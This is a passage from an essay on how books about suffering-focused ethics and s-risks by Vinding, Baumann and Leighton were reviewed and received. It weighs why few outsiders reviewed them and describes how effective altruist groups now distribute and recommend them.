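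Crisp's endorsement is more independent and more restrained than most. He wrote that nearly all of us should attach much greater weight to preventing severe suffering, and that Leighton offers "many highly suggestive arguments" for this. A person can agree with Crisp and still think that enough happiness could outweigh severe suffering.

### Why did so few outsiders review them?

The simplest explanation is that Vinding and Baumann published the books themselves. Newspaper editors choose from far more books than they can review and rely on publishers to tell them which are worth their time. Vinding and Baumann had no publisher's publicity department to do this. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its usual budget at about $125,000 a year, which had to pay for research, staff and events as well as books. At the end of 2023, the Center was still asking donors to fund a publicity campaign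 for Vinding's next book.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a longtermist book for general readers, came out about two months before *Avoiding the Worst*. It had a large publisher and a major publicity campaign, and newspapers in Britain and the United States reviewed it. So journalists were willing to write about the distant future in 2022. But MacAskill was also a well-known Oxford philosopher with a more hopeful message, so we cannot tell how much difference the publisher made to the coverage.

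Leighton's *The Tango of Ethics* also seems to have attracted no major reviews, although an academic press, Imprint Academic, published it and an Oxford professor endorsed it. His announcement of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum received only brief comments. One reader looked forward to the sections on measuring suffering and on artificial suffering, and another liked the cover. His experience suggests that having a publisher does not always bring reviews, but Imprint Academic is a small specialist press, and a larger one might have found him more reviewers.

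The subject may also have discouraged people. In his endorsement of Vinding's book, Metzinger wrote of the problem of suffering, "Nobody wants to go there. It is not good for your academic career." A commenter on Vinding's announcement wrote that it is hard to tell an inspiring story about reducing suffering, because the best possible result is the absence of something. Both explanations are plausible and fit Vinding's claim that people avoid thinking about suffering. They are also convenient for the authors, because they imply that the books were not neglected for their quality.

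Some philosophers have written about the subject. Gustafsson published a criticism of negative utilitarianism in 2022, and Häyry a revised version of the theory in 2023. Academics interested in these ideas could write about one another's peer-reviewed articles and had little professional reason to review a self-published book. *Avoiding the Worst* was also an introduction for effective altruists, while academic journals mostly look for original research.

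Length is a less convincing explanation, because reviewers often read much longer books than Vinding's, and Baumann's is very short. Some readers did find Vinding's book long or dry, and its Libro.fm audiobook lasts almost nine hours, more than three times as long as Baumann's.

Few outsiders reviewed the books, so specialists who disagree with the authors have hardly tested the arguments in public. Neither the forum reviewer nor the contest reviewer was a leading expert on population ethics or forecasting. A detailed review by a classical utilitarian philosopher would test Vinding's arguments better than a hundred more Goodreads ratings.

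### Who reads and uses the books now?

The authors' organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, has given away thousands of copies of its books, including digital ones, according to its *CRS fundraiser 2024* (2024). These included 250 copies of *Avoiding the Worst* at an effective altruism conference in London that year and more than 100 of its books at another in the Nordic countries. Nobody knows how many recipients read them, since people can easily take a free book without reading it.

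Effective altruists also recommend Baumann's book to newcomers. In 2023, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a share of their income, added it to its recommended resources. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, lists the book as further reading on s-risks, after Max Daniel's talk and two of Baumann's essays. In 2024, the Center ran its first fellowship, a course introducing s-risks, and planned online reading groups for its books.

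Several later posts on the Effective Altruism Forum link to Baumann's announcement. One from December 2022 calls for a compassionate form of longtermism, and one from July 2023 explains why our successors might not care about suffering. Another, from August 2023, rejects the idea that technological progress tends to favour methods that cause less suffering. Baumann had given a version of that idea as a reason for optimism, so some people who used his work were more pessimistic than he was.

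Vinding later won support from Peter Singer, a much more famous philosopher whose work inspired many effective altruists. *New book*, Vinding's 2026 announcement of *Compassionate Purpose*, quotes Singer telling people to read it because it might change their lives. Singer is a classical utilitarian, so his support came from outside the suffering-focused circle. But he was recommending a book about how to live compassionately, which people can find useful even if they think enough happiness can outweigh any suffering.
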